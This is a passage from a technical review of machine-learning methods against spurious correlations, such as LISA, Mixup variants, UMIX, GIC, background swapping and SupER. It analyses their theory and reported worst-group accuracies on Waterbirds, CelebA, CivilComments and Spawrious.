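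CutMix, a variant of Mixup, pastes a rectangle from one image onto the other and weights the labels by area. Manifold Mixup, another variant, blends a network's internal features, so it can be used on text. When Yao and colleagues compared LISA with other methods, they used ordinary Mixup on Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, CutMix on CelebA and Manifold Mixup on CivilComments.

### Why random mixing keeps the spurious correlation

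Let y be 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, and let a be 1 for water backgrounds and 0 for land. Mixup blends the attribute along with the label, so a blend has an attribute ã = λa_i + (1 − λ)a_j. The two examples are independent draws, so for a fixed λ the cross terms vanish and the covariance is λ² Cov(a, y) + (1 − λ)² Cov(a, y). The means of ã and ỹ do not depend on λ, so averaging over λ adds no further term:

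Cov(ã, ỹ) = E[λ² + (1 − λ)²] · Cov(a, y)

The same calculation gives Var(ã) = E[λ² + (1 − λ)²] · Var(a), and the label's variance is scaled by the same factor. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so the factor cancels. Yao and colleagues draw λ from the Beta(2, 2) distribution, for which the factor is 0.6. Mixing leaves the correlation between background and label at 0.87 on Waterbirds, and the correlation between gender and hair colour at 0.31 on CelebA.

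The factor is also the same for every pair of input features. With unlimited data, linear regression therefore gives the same coefficients on the blends as on the original examples, and Yao and colleagues prove that the worst-group error is also the same. Neural networks are not linear, so Mixup can still change what they learn, but it has no mechanism for making them rely less on the background.

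Mixup does not give rare groups more weight either. Waterbirds on land still make up 1.2% of the examples it blends, and 73% of the examples they are blended with are landbirds on land.

### How LISA removes it

LISA blends pairs of examples that have either the same label and different attributes or the same attribute and different labels.

Mixing a waterbird on land with a waterbird on water gives a label of 1 for any λ and an attribute of either λ or 1 − λ. Mixing two landbirds on different backgrounds gives a label of 0 and the same two possible attributes. Because λ and 1 − λ have the same distribution, the mixed attribute is distributed identically for both labels, so it is independent of the label and their correlation is zero.

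When a landbird and a waterbird are both on land, their blend has an attribute of 0 and a label of λ or 1 − λ. A pair on water has an attribute of 1 and the same label distribution, so here the mixed label is independent of the attribute. In both kinds of blend, the image of the bird still matches the label because image and label are mixed in the same proportion.

When LISA uses both kinds of pair, the combined correlation is exactly zero if the labels and attributes are each evenly balanced. Waterbirds is not balanced. If LISA draws the first image of each pair from the training set as it is and uses the two kinds equally often, the correlation is about −0.12, still far from 0.87.

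LISA needs an attribute label for every training example, as GroupDRO does. Its choice of pairs also changes how often each group appears. Every same-label pair of waterbirds must include one of the 56 on land, and so must every same-background pair on land. The table gives each group's share of the images that go into the pairs on Waterbirds, in percent:

| Group | Training data | Same label, different backgrounds | Same background, different labels |
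|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0 | 38.4 | 37.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8 | 38.4 | 12.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 11.6 | 37.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0 | 11.6 | 12.9 |

The background would be uncorrelated with the label in both kinds of pair even if LISA never blended the images. In their experiments, Yao and colleagues also drew a batch from every group at each step, so each group supplied 25% of the examples. LISA therefore uses group information both to choose pairs and to balance batches, and we cannot tell from its scores alone whether the blending or the balancing is responsible for its performance.

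### What the theory covers

A small linear example shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. Suppose a model has one bird feature and one background feature as inputs, and the two values of each feature are three standard deviations of the noise apart. The two types of bird are equally common, and 5% of each type appear on the other type's usual background. The regression formulas in Yao and colleagues' proofs imply that ERM and Mixup both give the background 63% as much weight as the bird. Their error is 32% in the rare groups and 2% in the common ones. LISA gives the background no weight and has an error of 6.7% in every group, which is the lowest possible without using the background.

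In this model, reweighting the four groups to equal size gives the same rule as LISA. Once the groups are balanced, the background no longer predicts the label, so ordinary regression ignores it. Any advantage of LISA over reweighting must come from something the model leaves out, such as a network's ability to memorise rare images.

Yao and colleagues' main theorem on subpopulation shift compares LISA only with ERM and Mixup. It concerns linear regression and assumes that

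- the features in each group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ,
- the difference Δ between the average features of the two labels is the same for both attributes,
- the labels and the attributes are evenly balanced, and each of the two rare groups has a share α below 1/4,
- ξ < min(‖Δ̃‖/‖Δ‖, ‖Δ‖/‖Δ̃‖) − Cα, and
- E[λ²]/max(Var(λ), 1/4) ≥ ‖Δ̃‖² + ‖Δ̃‖‖Δ‖.

Here Δ̃ is the difference between the labels when both attributes are pooled, so it includes the spurious part. Lengths are measured in units of the noise, ξ is the cosine of the angle between Δ and Δ̃, and C is a large enough constant. A small ξ means that the spurious attribute makes the pooled difference point in a very different direction from the true one. Under these assumptions, LISA's worst-group error is lower than ERM's and Mixup's, up to a sampling term of order (p log n)/n + p/(αn) for n examples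 with p features. This holds for any mix of the two kinds of pair.

The last two assumptions are restrictive. With Beta(2, 2), the left side of the final condition is 1.2. If Δ and Δ̃ are equally long, neither can exceed 0.77, and even the ideal linear rule is wrong about 35% of the time when classes are that close. The small model above violates both conditions, although LISA works perfectly there. The sampling term is also large, because αn is the size of a rare group. With 56 images and the 2,048 features in the last layer of a ResNet-50, p/(αn) is about 37, so the bound guarantees nothing about the error rate. The covariance argument explains LISA better than the theorem does.

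### Ablations: pairing against balancing

Yao and colleagues tested LISA against simpler ways of mixing, including ordinary Mixup and in-group mixing, which blends only examples with the same label and attribute. They also combined each with reweighting. Han, Liang and colleagues (2022) reprinted the ERM, Mixup and in-group scores for three of the datasets as baselines in *UMIX*. The table gives worst-group accuracies and repeats the plain reweighting results from the earlier comparison.

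| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Mixup | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| In-group mixing | 24.0 | 68.0 | 58.3 | 69.2 |
| Reweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Mixup with reweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| In-group mixing with reweighting | 71.6 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 69.3 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

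On the three image datasets, Mixup alone does little or nothing for the worst group, which is consistent with the covariance argument. In-group mixing also preserves the correlation, because it changes neither the label nor the attribute, yet it beats ERM on all three datasets. One possible reason is that it makes rare images harder to memorise, since 56 images of waterbirds on land form 1,540 different pairs. Han and colleagues suggest that the gains from in-group mixing are small because it does not increase the influence of rare groups on the training objective.

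Most of LISA's improvement over Mixup comes from reweighting. Adding reweighting to Mixup raises worst-group accuracy by 68.7 points on Colored MNIST, 29.4 on Waterbirds and 41.6 on CelebA. LISA adds another 1.5, 3.6 and 1.3 points. On Waterbirds, LISA is only 1.2 points ahead of reweighting alone, and the error bars overlap. On CelebA, it leads reweighting alone by 6.0 points, but Mixup with reweighting already gains 4.7 of them.

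CivilComments does not fit this pattern. Mixup beats ERM by 11.2 points, reweighting does not improve Mixup, and LISA scores 3.3 points higher than the best of the simpler combinations. Yao and colleagues used only same-label pairs for LISA on this dataset because they expected such pairs to help more with eight identities than with two backgrounds. The ERM score comes from Koh and colleagues' earlier experiment, so the gap between ERM and Mixup may partly reflect different settings.

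A similar problem affects the drop in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 63.7% with ERM to 56.2% with Mixup. The average accuracies, 97.0% for ERM and 81.0% for Mixup, are also hard to reconcile. If both averages weight the groups by their training shares, Mixup must have scored 82% or less on the two common groups combined. Either Mixup also failed on easy images, or Yao and colleagues averaged its results differently. It is safer to conclude that Mixup does not help the worst group on Waterbirds than to rely on the exact size of the drop.

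LISA nevertheless beats GroupDRO by 4.7 points on Colored MNIST, 2.1 on CelebA and 2.6 on CivilComments, and trails it by 1.4 on Waterbirds. It scores higher than V-REx and IRM on all four datasets. When Yao and colleagues tried the two kinds of pair separately on the image datasets, both helped, and same-attribute pairs did slightly better.

They also measured how much a network's outputs differ between the two backgrounds for birds of the same type. On Waterbirds, this divergence was 1.89 for ERM, 2.91 for Mixup and 0.13 for LISA. The networks trained with LISA were therefore much less sensitive to the background than those trained with ERM, while Mixup, if anything, increased this sensitivity.

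To rule out a general benefit of augmentation, Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison on data with the same number of examples in every group. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 88.1%, Mixup 88.2% and LISA 87.1%. On CelebA, ERM scored 86.1%, Mixup 88.9% and LISA 87.2%. LISA lost its advantage once the spurious correlation was gone. Yao and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that LISA works by removing the correlation, but a method that worked purely by balancing the groups would give the same result.

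Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, ran the missing control by selecting pairs with the same kinds of rule as LISA but leaving the images unblended. They put both images into the batch, then dropped half of the batch at random to keep its size constant, so any gain over ERM must come from the changed group proportions. On Waterbirds, with nine runs per method, the selection rules ranked in much the same order with and without blending. The best form of selective mixing was no better than sampling the four groups equally, and Teney and colleagues attribute its success on this dataset entirely to resampling. Ordinary Mixup did worse than ERM in their experiments too.

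Blending did help on another of their datasets, yearbook portraits from different periods. Blending only within a class, which leaves the class proportions unchanged, clearly beat ERM. Combining it with balanced classes gave the best result, so the two can complement each other. On Waterbirds, though, there is only weak evidence that blending has a benefit of its own.

### UMIX: mixing with weights for uncertain examples

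UMIX tries to give rare groups more weight without attribute labels in the training set. It assumes that an ordinary network gets rare examples wrong more often during training, and works in three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM and record its prediction for every training example after each epoch in a chosen period.
2. Let u_i be the fraction of those epochs in which example i was misclassified, and set its weight to w_i = ηu_i + 1, where η is a tuned constant.
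3. Train a new network on blends, with the loss w_i λ ℓ(x̃, y_i) + (1 − λ) w_j ℓ(x̃, y_j). On Waterbirds and CelebA, half of the training steps use single examples instead.

On Waterbirds, Han and colleagues set η to 80 and counted errors over about 50 epochs. An image the first network always got wrong has a weight of 81, and one it always got right has a weight of 1.

The weights change the blended label as well as the size of the loss. With cross-entropy, as Han, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift*, show, UMIX is equivalent to giving the whole blend a weight of w̄ = λw_i + (1 − λ)w_j and the label

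ȳ = [λw_i y_i + (1 − λ)w_j y_j] / w̄

Suppose λ is one half, and a waterbird on land with a weight of 41 is mixed with a landbird on land with a weight of 1. The blend shows both birds equally, but its label is 98% waterbird and its loss is multiplied by 21. As a result, a land background goes with the label "waterbird" far more often than it does under ordinary Mixup. The 2023 paper also adds a version for known groups that weights each example by exp(C/√n_g), where n_g is the size of the example's group and C is a constant.

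UMIX reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.0% on Waterbirds, 85.3% on CelebA and 70.1% on CivilComments. These accuracies are 33.8, 38.9 and 2.9 points higher than ordinary Mixup's. The experiments differed in more than the weights, because on Waterbirds Han and colleagues used a weight penalty 10,000 times as strong as the one Yao and colleagues list for their experiments.

The strong penalty probably matters in the first step too. A network that fits every training image makes no errors late in training, so all the weights would be close to 1. With a penalty of this strength, Sagawa and colleagues' ERM model misclassified most of the worst group's training images.

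A fairer comparison is with JTT ("just train twice"), which also trains an ERM model first and then gives more weight to the examples it misclassified, but does not blend examples. JTT scored 86.0%, 81.1% and 67.4% on the same three datasets, 2.7 to 4.2 points below UMIX. On CelebA, the gap is about the size of UMIX's error bar. Han and colleagues did not test their weights without blending, and JTT uses a cruder measure of difficulty, so it is unclear how much of UMIX's lead comes from blending.

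UMIX uses group labels in the validation set to choose the model. When Han and colleagues chose the stopping epoch by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.1 points on Waterbirds and 0.7 on CelebA, much less than the losses of 10 points or more that Idrissi and colleagues found for other methods. Han and colleagues mention changing only how they chose the epoch, so they may still have tuned the other settings with group labels.

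Han and colleagues also derive a bound on the gap between training and test loss for generalised linear models. Mixing acts roughly like a penalty on large outputs, and the bound then depends on the number of dimensions the data occupy, not the number of input features. This supports the idea that mixing limits overfitting to heavily weighted examples. It does not address spurious attributes or solve a problem that Han and colleagues acknowledge, which is that mislabelled images also look "uncertain" and receive high weights.

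### GIC: LISA with inferred groups

Another way to avoid attribute labels is to infer them and then apply LISA. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, do this with a method called GIC. It needs a comparison dataset whose groups have different proportions from those in the training set, such as the validation set. GIC trains a classifier for the unknown attribute, with output ŝ, by minimising

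H(y, ŝ) − γ · KL(P_train(y | ŝ) ‖ P_comparison(y | ŝ))

The first term is the cross-entropy between the label and the output, so it favours outputs that match the label in training. The second term favours outputs whose relation to the label differs between the two datasets, and γ sets its strength. On Waterbirds, an output based on the background does well on both terms, because the background predicts the bird in training but not in the validation set, where Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds. The second term doesn't favour an output based on the bird itself, because its relation to the label is the same in both datasets.

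Selective mixing with the inferred groups scored 86.3% on Waterbirds, 89.4% on CelebA and 72.5% on CivilComments, compared with 89.2%, 89.3% and 72.6% for LISA with the true attribute labels. GIC's scores changed by less than a point when the comparison data had no class labels. As with UMIX, validation group labels still determined when to stop training.

Han and Zou also combined three ways of inferring groups with four ways of using them. ERM inference treats the errors of an ordinary model as the rare groups, and EI is the inference step of EIIL. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, then on CelebA.

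| Groups inferred by | GroupDRO | Subsampling | Upsampling | Selective mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.6 / 77.2 | 79.4 / 78.5 | 83.8 / 81.5 | 82.1 / 80.6 |
| EI | 77.2 / 81.7 | 81.9 / 82.8 | 81.3 / 84.8 | 85.7 / 84.9 |
| GIC | 80.2 / 82.1 | 83.5 / 86.1 | 84.1 / 87.2 | 86.3 / 89.4 |

Mixing beats the best form of resampling by 2.2 points on both datasets when the groups are inferred by GIC, but it is slightly worse than upsampling when they are inferred by ERM. Mixing may therefore help more when the groups are inferred than when they are known, but only if the inference is good enough.

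Han and Zou's explanation is that GIC's mistakes do little harm to mixing. In most of the CelebA mistakes they examined, GIC had classed a short-haired woman as a man. Resampling a group that contains such mistakes adds more blond women, who are already common. Mixing can still help, because blending images of a long-haired and a short-haired blond person weakens the link between blond hair and typically female features. Han and Zou support this with example images, not a separate experiment.

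### Replacing the background instead of blending it

Blending dilutes the background and the bird together. For images, there is a more direct option, which is to keep the bird and change only the background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, do this with a method called AutoBackSwap:

1. Mark which patches show the bird in a few hundred images (287 for Waterbirds), and train a detector on them.
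2. Use the detector to cut the bird out of every training image.
3. Fill the hole in each background with an image-generation model.
4. During training, paste each bird onto a randomly chosen background, after resizing, moving and rotating it.

The method does not require knowing which backgrounds show water. It picks one of the two bird types at random, then takes a background from an image of that type. Since about 95% of waterbird backgrounds and about 5% of landbird backgrounds show water, half of the new images have water, whichever bird is in front. Bird type and background are then uncorrelated, as with LISA, but the images are more varied. All 1,113 waterbirds in the training set appear on land, whereas reweighting can only repeat the 56 that already did. LISA also combines more waterbirds with land backgrounds, but only by blending their images with one of those 56.

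Roder and Schweighofer compared several methods on Waterbirds, using pretrained ResNet-50s and five runs each. AutoBackSwap had the highest worst-group accuracy, more than 2 points above DFR's 90.7%. GroupDRO reached 82.2% and ERM 74.9%. Combining Mixup, CutMix and random colour changes gave 74.3%, no better than ERM, and lowered overall accuracy from 93.6% to 87.4%. This comparison with ERM is better controlled than the one between 63.7% and 56.2% because the same researchers trained both models, but it does not separate Mixup's effect from that of the other two augmentations.

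Almost all the methods in this comparison, including AutoBackSwap, used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop training. That may explain GroupDRO's low score, since it depends heavily on validation group labels. AutoBackSwap needed no group labels at any stage, but it did need the hand-marked patches and the knowledge that the background was the problem. The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered less, since replacing the missing region with scrambled pixels or a constant colour often worked nearly as well.

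Newer image generators can also create backgrounds that are not in the training set. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes repainting the background of every Waterbirds training image four times, as an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain landscape and a forest floor. Every bird then has two water and two land versions, so the background does not predict the label among these versions.

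Cutting and pasting works on Waterbirds because the bird and the background occupy different pixels. In CelebA, no single region can be masked to remove gender without affecting the rest of the face. *DDB* (2025) uses a diffusion model for inpainting and includes CelebA among its test datasets. Such an edit has to change the apparent gender without changing the hair colour, and any error can introduce a new spurious attribute.

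## When the rare groups are missing from training

Most of the methods described so far rely on the few training images in which the spurious attribute and the label disagree, for example by reweighting or blending them. Waterbirds has 240 such images, but another training set may have none. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on a version of Waterbirds whose training set consists of 3,694 landbirds on land and 1,101 waterbirds on water. The validation and test sets still contain all four groups.

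### Why an empty group differs from a small one

Reweighting and GroupDRO work by weighting the groups' training losses. An empty group has no training loss, so no weight can make errors on it affect training. Weighting by inverse frequency would divide by zero, and subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would leave no data. In practice, the methods run on the groups that remain. In this version of Waterbirds, those two groups are the same as the two classes, so the group labels add no information beyond the class labels.

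The background-only rule is now right on every training image. Liu and colleagues ask what would happen if the task were instead to tell water backgrounds from land backgrounds. Every image would keep its label of 0 or 1, so the training data for the two tasks would be identical, although the correct solutions differ. A method that uses only these images and labels cannot determine which task the user means. If a network still relies on the bird rather than the background, the reason must be its architecture, pretraining or training algorithm.

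A theorem in the same paper shows how the problem grows as the correlation approaches 100%. In its setting, linear regression uses two equally large sets of features, only one of which determines the label. The two sets have a correlation of ρ in training and none at test. If each feature varies as much at test as in training, then to reach the same expected error, a model that uses both sets needs 2/(1 − ρ²) times as much data as one that uses only the set that determines the label. That is about 21 times as much for ρ = 0.95 and 101 times for ρ = 0.99, while no amount of data is enough at ρ = 1.

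Dividing the data into environments does not help either. The background-only rule makes no errors on any subset of the training images, so its risk is the same in every environment and the V-REx penalty is zero. The rule is also optimal in every environment, as IRM requires. Invariance methods need the background to predict the label more reliably in some environments than in others, so at least one environment must contain images that break the correlation.

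Training images that break the spurious correlation do not always help an invariance method if there is only one environment. Li and Xie (2025), in *Feature Matching Intervention*, trained several methods on a single Colored MNIST environment, where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and tested them where it agrees 10% of the time. Even with test-domain validation, V-REx scored 12.3% and ERM 12.1%. Their method, FMI, reached 71.1% (30.7% with training-domain validation). FMI trains an ordinary network and uses its predictions to subsample the data for a second network, so that each predicted label is right exactly half the time. If the first network relies on colour, colour no longer predicts the label in the subsample. This works because 10% of the training images have the "wrong" colour. With a perfect correlation, the first network could be right on every image, and FMI would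 have no errors to build a balanced subsample from.

LISA has a similar problem because it mixes pairs of images that share either a label or a background, but not both. When all waterbirds are on water and all landbirds are on land, there are no such pairs. Ordinary Mixup can still run, but it leaves the correlation in place, as before. Background swapping is an exception among the augmentation methods because it separates the bird from the background, so it can paste a waterbird onto land even if no training image shows the two together.

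### Waterbirds with a perfect correlation

Liu and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds with a 95% and a 100% correlation in training:

| Method | Extra information used in training | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| Reweighting | group labels | 89.3 | 56.4 |
| GroupDRO | group labels | 87.2 | 56.5 |
| DFR | group labels | 89.7 | 48.2 |
| IRM | environments | 76.2 | 57.0 |
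| JTT | none | 86.4 | 61.3 |
| CnC | none | 86.5 | 62.1 |
| SupER | the word "bird" and a vision-language model | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| ERM on images without backgrounds | the location of the bird | 85.6 | 83.0 |

GroupDRO leads IRM by 11 points when the rare groups are small, but the two are level when those groups are empty. Both still score about 10 points higher than ERM, and class balance is a likely reason. Weighting the two remaining groups equally gives each waterbird 3.4 times the weight of a landbird, which should help with waterbirds on land. Reweighting does this and scores the same as GroupDRO. IRM also does this if it uses the groups as its environments, which seems likely because Liu and colleagues list it among the methods that use group information.

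JTT and CnC do slightly better without group labels. Like JTT, CnC uses an ordinary model's behaviour to guide a second model, but it does so by contrastive learning, which pulls the features of some images together and pushes others apart. Both methods are more than 17 points behind SupER, the paper's own method.

DFR's low score is surprising because DFR normally fits its last layer to validation images, and the validation set here contains 133 waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues had also found that a network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds still learned what the birds look like. Liu and colleagues may therefore have fitted the layer to training images, which lack the rare groups, so balancing the groups could not reduce the weight on the background. The score should not be taken as evidence that DFR fails when its validation data include the missing groups.

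The last row of the table shows that the missing images matter mainly for what they reveal about the background. Without backgrounds, leaving out the two rare groups costs ERM only 2.6 points, so the remaining images are nearly sufficient for learning to recognise the birds. (Several methods exceed the 85.6% in that row on the 95% version, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of possible overfitting to the benchmark.)

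SupER tells the network what kind of object to look at:

1. Give CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the prompt "a bird", and record which regions of each training image it relies on.
2. Train an encoder that turns each image into two sets of features, with a separate classifier for each set.
3. Penalise the first classifier for relying on regions other than CLIP's, and the second for relying on anything but the remaining regions.
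4. Discard the second classifier and predict with the first.

CLIP reaches only 47.9% on the 100% version without further training and 48.8% with it, so CLIP's accuracy alone does not explain SupER's. However, SupER depends heavily on the choice of word. Replacing "bird" with "animal" lowered its worst-group accuracy by 29.2 points on the 95% version and 44.8 points on the 100% version, where it fell below ERM. SupER also used validation group labels, because Liu and colleagues stopped its training at the highest worst-group validation accuracy to match earlier work. The groups missing from training therefore still influenced model selection.

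When the rare groups do have enough examples, group labels help more than SupER's hint. On SpuCo Dogs, where the task is to tell small dogs from big ones and each rare group has 500 training images, GroupDRO scored 83.8%, SupER 69.7% and IRM 50.0%.

### Spawrious

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used a text-to-image model to create pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. The test set pairs each breed with backgrounds that it never had in training. In the one-to-one variants, each breed has its own training background, apart from a small share of images on a background common to all four breeds. In the many-to-many variants, two breeds share two backgrounds and the other two breeds share two others. These are the pairings in the "easy" version of each, as Liu and colleagues list them:

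| Breed | One-to-one, training | One-to-one, test | Many-to-many, training | Many-to-many, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | desert, some beach | dirt | desert, mountain | dirt, jungle |
| Dachshund | jungle, some beach | snow | desert, mountain | dirt, jungle |
| Corgi | snow, some beach | jungle | dirt, jungle | desert, mountain |
| Labrador | dirt, some beach | desert | dirt, jungle | desert, mountain |

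(Roder and Schweighofer note that for the many-to-many variants, the official code does not match the description in the original paper, so other studies may have used different pairings.)

Neither type of variant has training images from the test groups, but the one-to-one variants do contain images that break the correlation. Each breed has 5,828 training images on its own background and 508 on the beach, which all breeds share. A rule that uses only the background, and guesses the breed in beach images, is right on 94% of the training images. If all eight training groups have equal weight, its accuracy falls to 62.5%. Group weights can therefore discourage a model from using the background even when no test group is available in training.

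In the many-to-many variants, all eight training groups have 3,168 images, so reweighting changes nothing. A network has to use the dog's appearance to tell a bulldog from a dachshund, because both appear in the desert and in the mountains. But it can still use the background to rule out corgis and labradors, a shortcut that works on every training image.

Splitting the data into the two training domains that Spawrious provides would not expose the shortcut either. In one domain bulldogs are in the desert and dachshunds in the mountains, and in the other it is the reverse. An invariance method could learn that desert does not predict "bulldog", but "desert or mountain" still predicts "bulldog or dachshund" in both domains. LISA could pair a bulldog and a dachshund that are both in the desert, but no valid pair would combine a bulldog with a corgi or a jungle background, so blending would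 leave the shortcut intact.

The worst-group accuracies fit this analysis fairly well:

| Method | One-to-one: easy | medium | hard | Many-to-many: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 78.4 | 63.4 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 52.7 | 50.7 |
| Reweighting | 87.4 | 67.9 | 75.9 | 72.9 | 52.7 | 50.7 |
| GroupDRO | 86.7 | 67.2 | 76.4 | 74.3 | 55.7 | 49.9 |
| DFR | 79.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 58.7 | 54.1 |
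| IRM | 78.4 | 64.5 | 64.9 | 77.9 | 57.1 | 50.7 |
| CnC | 90.0 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 78.7 |
| SupER | 82.7 | 80.3 | 83.8 | 87.4 | 83.4 | 79.9 |

Reweighting and GroupDRO beat ERM by 4 to 9 points on the one-to-one variants, and IRM by about 3 to 11. On the many-to-many variants, reweighting equals ERM, and GroupDRO and IRM are within 5 points of it. Liu and colleagues merged the two training domains into one, so IRM probably did not receive the original domains as environments.

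SupER has the most even scores, but its lead is smaller than the paper suggests. Liu and colleagues state that it beats the best competing method by 25.8 points on the hard many-to-many variant, but this is its lead over DFR, the best of the methods that use group information. CnC, which appears only in their full results, is 1.2 points behind SupER. CnC's score also shows that a method can do well on an unidentifiable task without extra labels, presumably because its training happens to favour the dog over the background.

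The difficulty levels do not reliably predict results. According to *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), they reflect how well a standard ERM model performs on each set of pairings, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, ERM did worse on the medium one-to-one variant than on the hard one.

### One Waterbirds group held out

Li and Xie also tested what happens when a single Waterbirds group is missing. They divided the dataset into four environments, one for each combination of bird and background, and used DomainBed to train on some and test on the rest. They describe the split inconsistently. According to the main text, the test environment was landbirds on water, which leaves the other three groups for training. But the results table's caption describes the test images as having land backgrounds, and another caption describes the training images as having water backgrounds, which would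 mean two groups for training and two for testing.

The scores fit the three training groups in the main text better than the two water groups alone. DANN, which trains features that do not reveal the environment, reached only 17.9%. If each group is an environment, features that hide the group also hide the label, so the network can do little better than predict the most common label in its batches. DomainBed draws equally from every training environment, so with the three groups in the main text, two thirds of each batch are waterbirds, and predicting "waterbird" is wrong for every landbird on water. With only the two water groups, the batches would be balanced and training would not favour either label.

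The accuracies below are averages of five runs with a ResNet-18, default hyperparameters and training-domain validation.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 54.8 ± 4.9 |
| IRM | 48.8 ± 3.9 |
| V-REx | 47.8 ± 0.9 |
| GroupDRO | 47.9 ± 3.2 |
| CORAL | 55.0 ± 3.5 |
| MMD | 62.2 ± 2.8 |
| FMI | 64.8 ± 8.0 |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 68.6 ± 1.0 |

On this reading, V-REx, IRM and GroupDRO were all given the true groups as environments and still did no better than ERM. In the three training groups, every water scene shows a waterbird. A network can therefore predict "waterbird" for any water scene, and use the bird's features only in land scenes, without any training errors. Neither weighting the groups nor equalizing their risks rules this out. The equal batches also mean that ERM was already balancing the groups, so GroupDRO had little to add.

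MMD, which matches the distribution of features across environments, beat ERM by 7.4 points. This gain may not reflect better recognition of birds. The test group contains only landbirds, so a method can improve its score by predicting "landbird" more often, and a model that gave every image that label would score 100%. Accuracy on the other three groups would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

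The same caution applies to CausIRL and FMI. CausIRL scored 3.8 points higher than FMI in Li and Xie's table, although they write that FMI consistently outperforms the other methods. They describe CausIRL as splitting each batch at random and penalising differences between the features of the two halves, so its score does not depend on comparing groups either.

### Eight training examples per rare group

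A network can memorise every example in a group that has only a handful. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* examined this situation with five image datasets, including CelebA, the tumour images of Camelyon17 and an artificial task with coloured squares. For four of them, the study built training sets of 800 images and validation sets of 200. In one version of each dataset, the attribute agreed with the label 98% of the time, and in the other, only one class had a skewed attribute. A rare group then had eight training images and two validation images. The fifth dataset, microscope images of ovarian follicles, kept its natural proportions.

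The study first trained a ResNet-18 from scratch with ERM on each of the nine dataset versions, then applied five methods to correct it. On the squares with 98% correlation, the ERM model was right on every training image in all four groups but reached only 1.8% on the worst group at test. Averaged over the nine versions, the results were:

| Method | Extra information used | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
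|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | none | 22.3 | 64.7 |
| DFR | group labels | 35.8 | 68.8 |
| GroupDRO | group labels | 48.4 | 71.3 |
| P-ClArC | group labels | 47.9 | 75.2 |
| RR-ClArC | group labels | 60.5 | 78.9 |
| CFKD | a generative model and an unbiased judge | 63.4 | 84.1 |

The two ClArC methods use the labels to find the direction in the network's features along which the spurious attribute varies. P-ClArC removes the features' component along that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to it. Both methods can therefore use common examples as well as rare ones to estimate the direction.

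DFR and GroupDRO were tested under unfavourable conditions. To give all methods the same data, the study fitted DFR's last layer to 32 training images, eight from each group, instead of held-out ones. The ERM model usually classified all 32 correctly already, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. GroupDRO started from a trained ERM model, which had often memorised the rare images. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how either method would perform with more data, or how GroupDRO would perform if used from the start of training.

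CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) does not need group labels, but it uses more information than any of the others:

1. For each image, a generative model makes a small edit that changes the classifier's prediction.
2. A judge decides whether the true label has changed as well.
3. If it has not, the edit probably altered the spurious attribute. The edited image joins the training set with its original label.
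4. The classifier's last layer trains on the enlarged set.

The judge would normally be a human expert. In the experiments, it was a second classifier trained on data with equal numbers from every group. The other methods had no such data. CFKD had the highest average over groups on six of the nine dataset versions, but on one version of Camelyon17 it did not help and DFR did best.

The methods that used group labels had too little validation data to choose settings reliably. If a rare group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The study also repeated the experiments with group labels inferred by SpRAy, which clusters images by the regions that influence the classifier. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. On one CelebA version, only 20% of the images it assigned to one rare group belonged there, yet GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy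 rose from 4.8% with the true labels to 40.8% with the inferred ones. Less accurate labels should not improve performance, and the study attributes such swings mainly to the tiny validation groups.

If a group has no training examples, CFKD is the only one of the five methods that is applicable, according to the study. GroupDRO and DFR need training examples from every group, and the ClArC methods need at least one class that occurs with both values of the attribute. CFKD can generate the missing combinations, as long as the judge can label kinds of images that are absent from the training set.

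## Why one method gets different scores on one dataset

Waterbirds and CelebA have fixed training and test sets, yet published scores for the same method can differ by more than 20 points. For IRM on CelebA, Yao and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 77.8%, while SubpopBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, lists 63.0%. For Mixup on Waterbirds, Han and colleagues list 56.2% in the UMIX paper, while SubpopBench lists 77.5%. This gap changes how Mixup compares with ERM, since it scores below ERM in the UMIX paper's table but above ERM in SubpopBench.

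Other scores from the same two studies help to narrow down the causes:

| Method and dataset | Yao and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, CelebA | 77.8 | 63.0 | −14.8 |
| IRM, Waterbirds | 75.6 | 74.5 | −1.1 |
| Mixup, Waterbirds | 56.2 | 77.5 | +21.3 |
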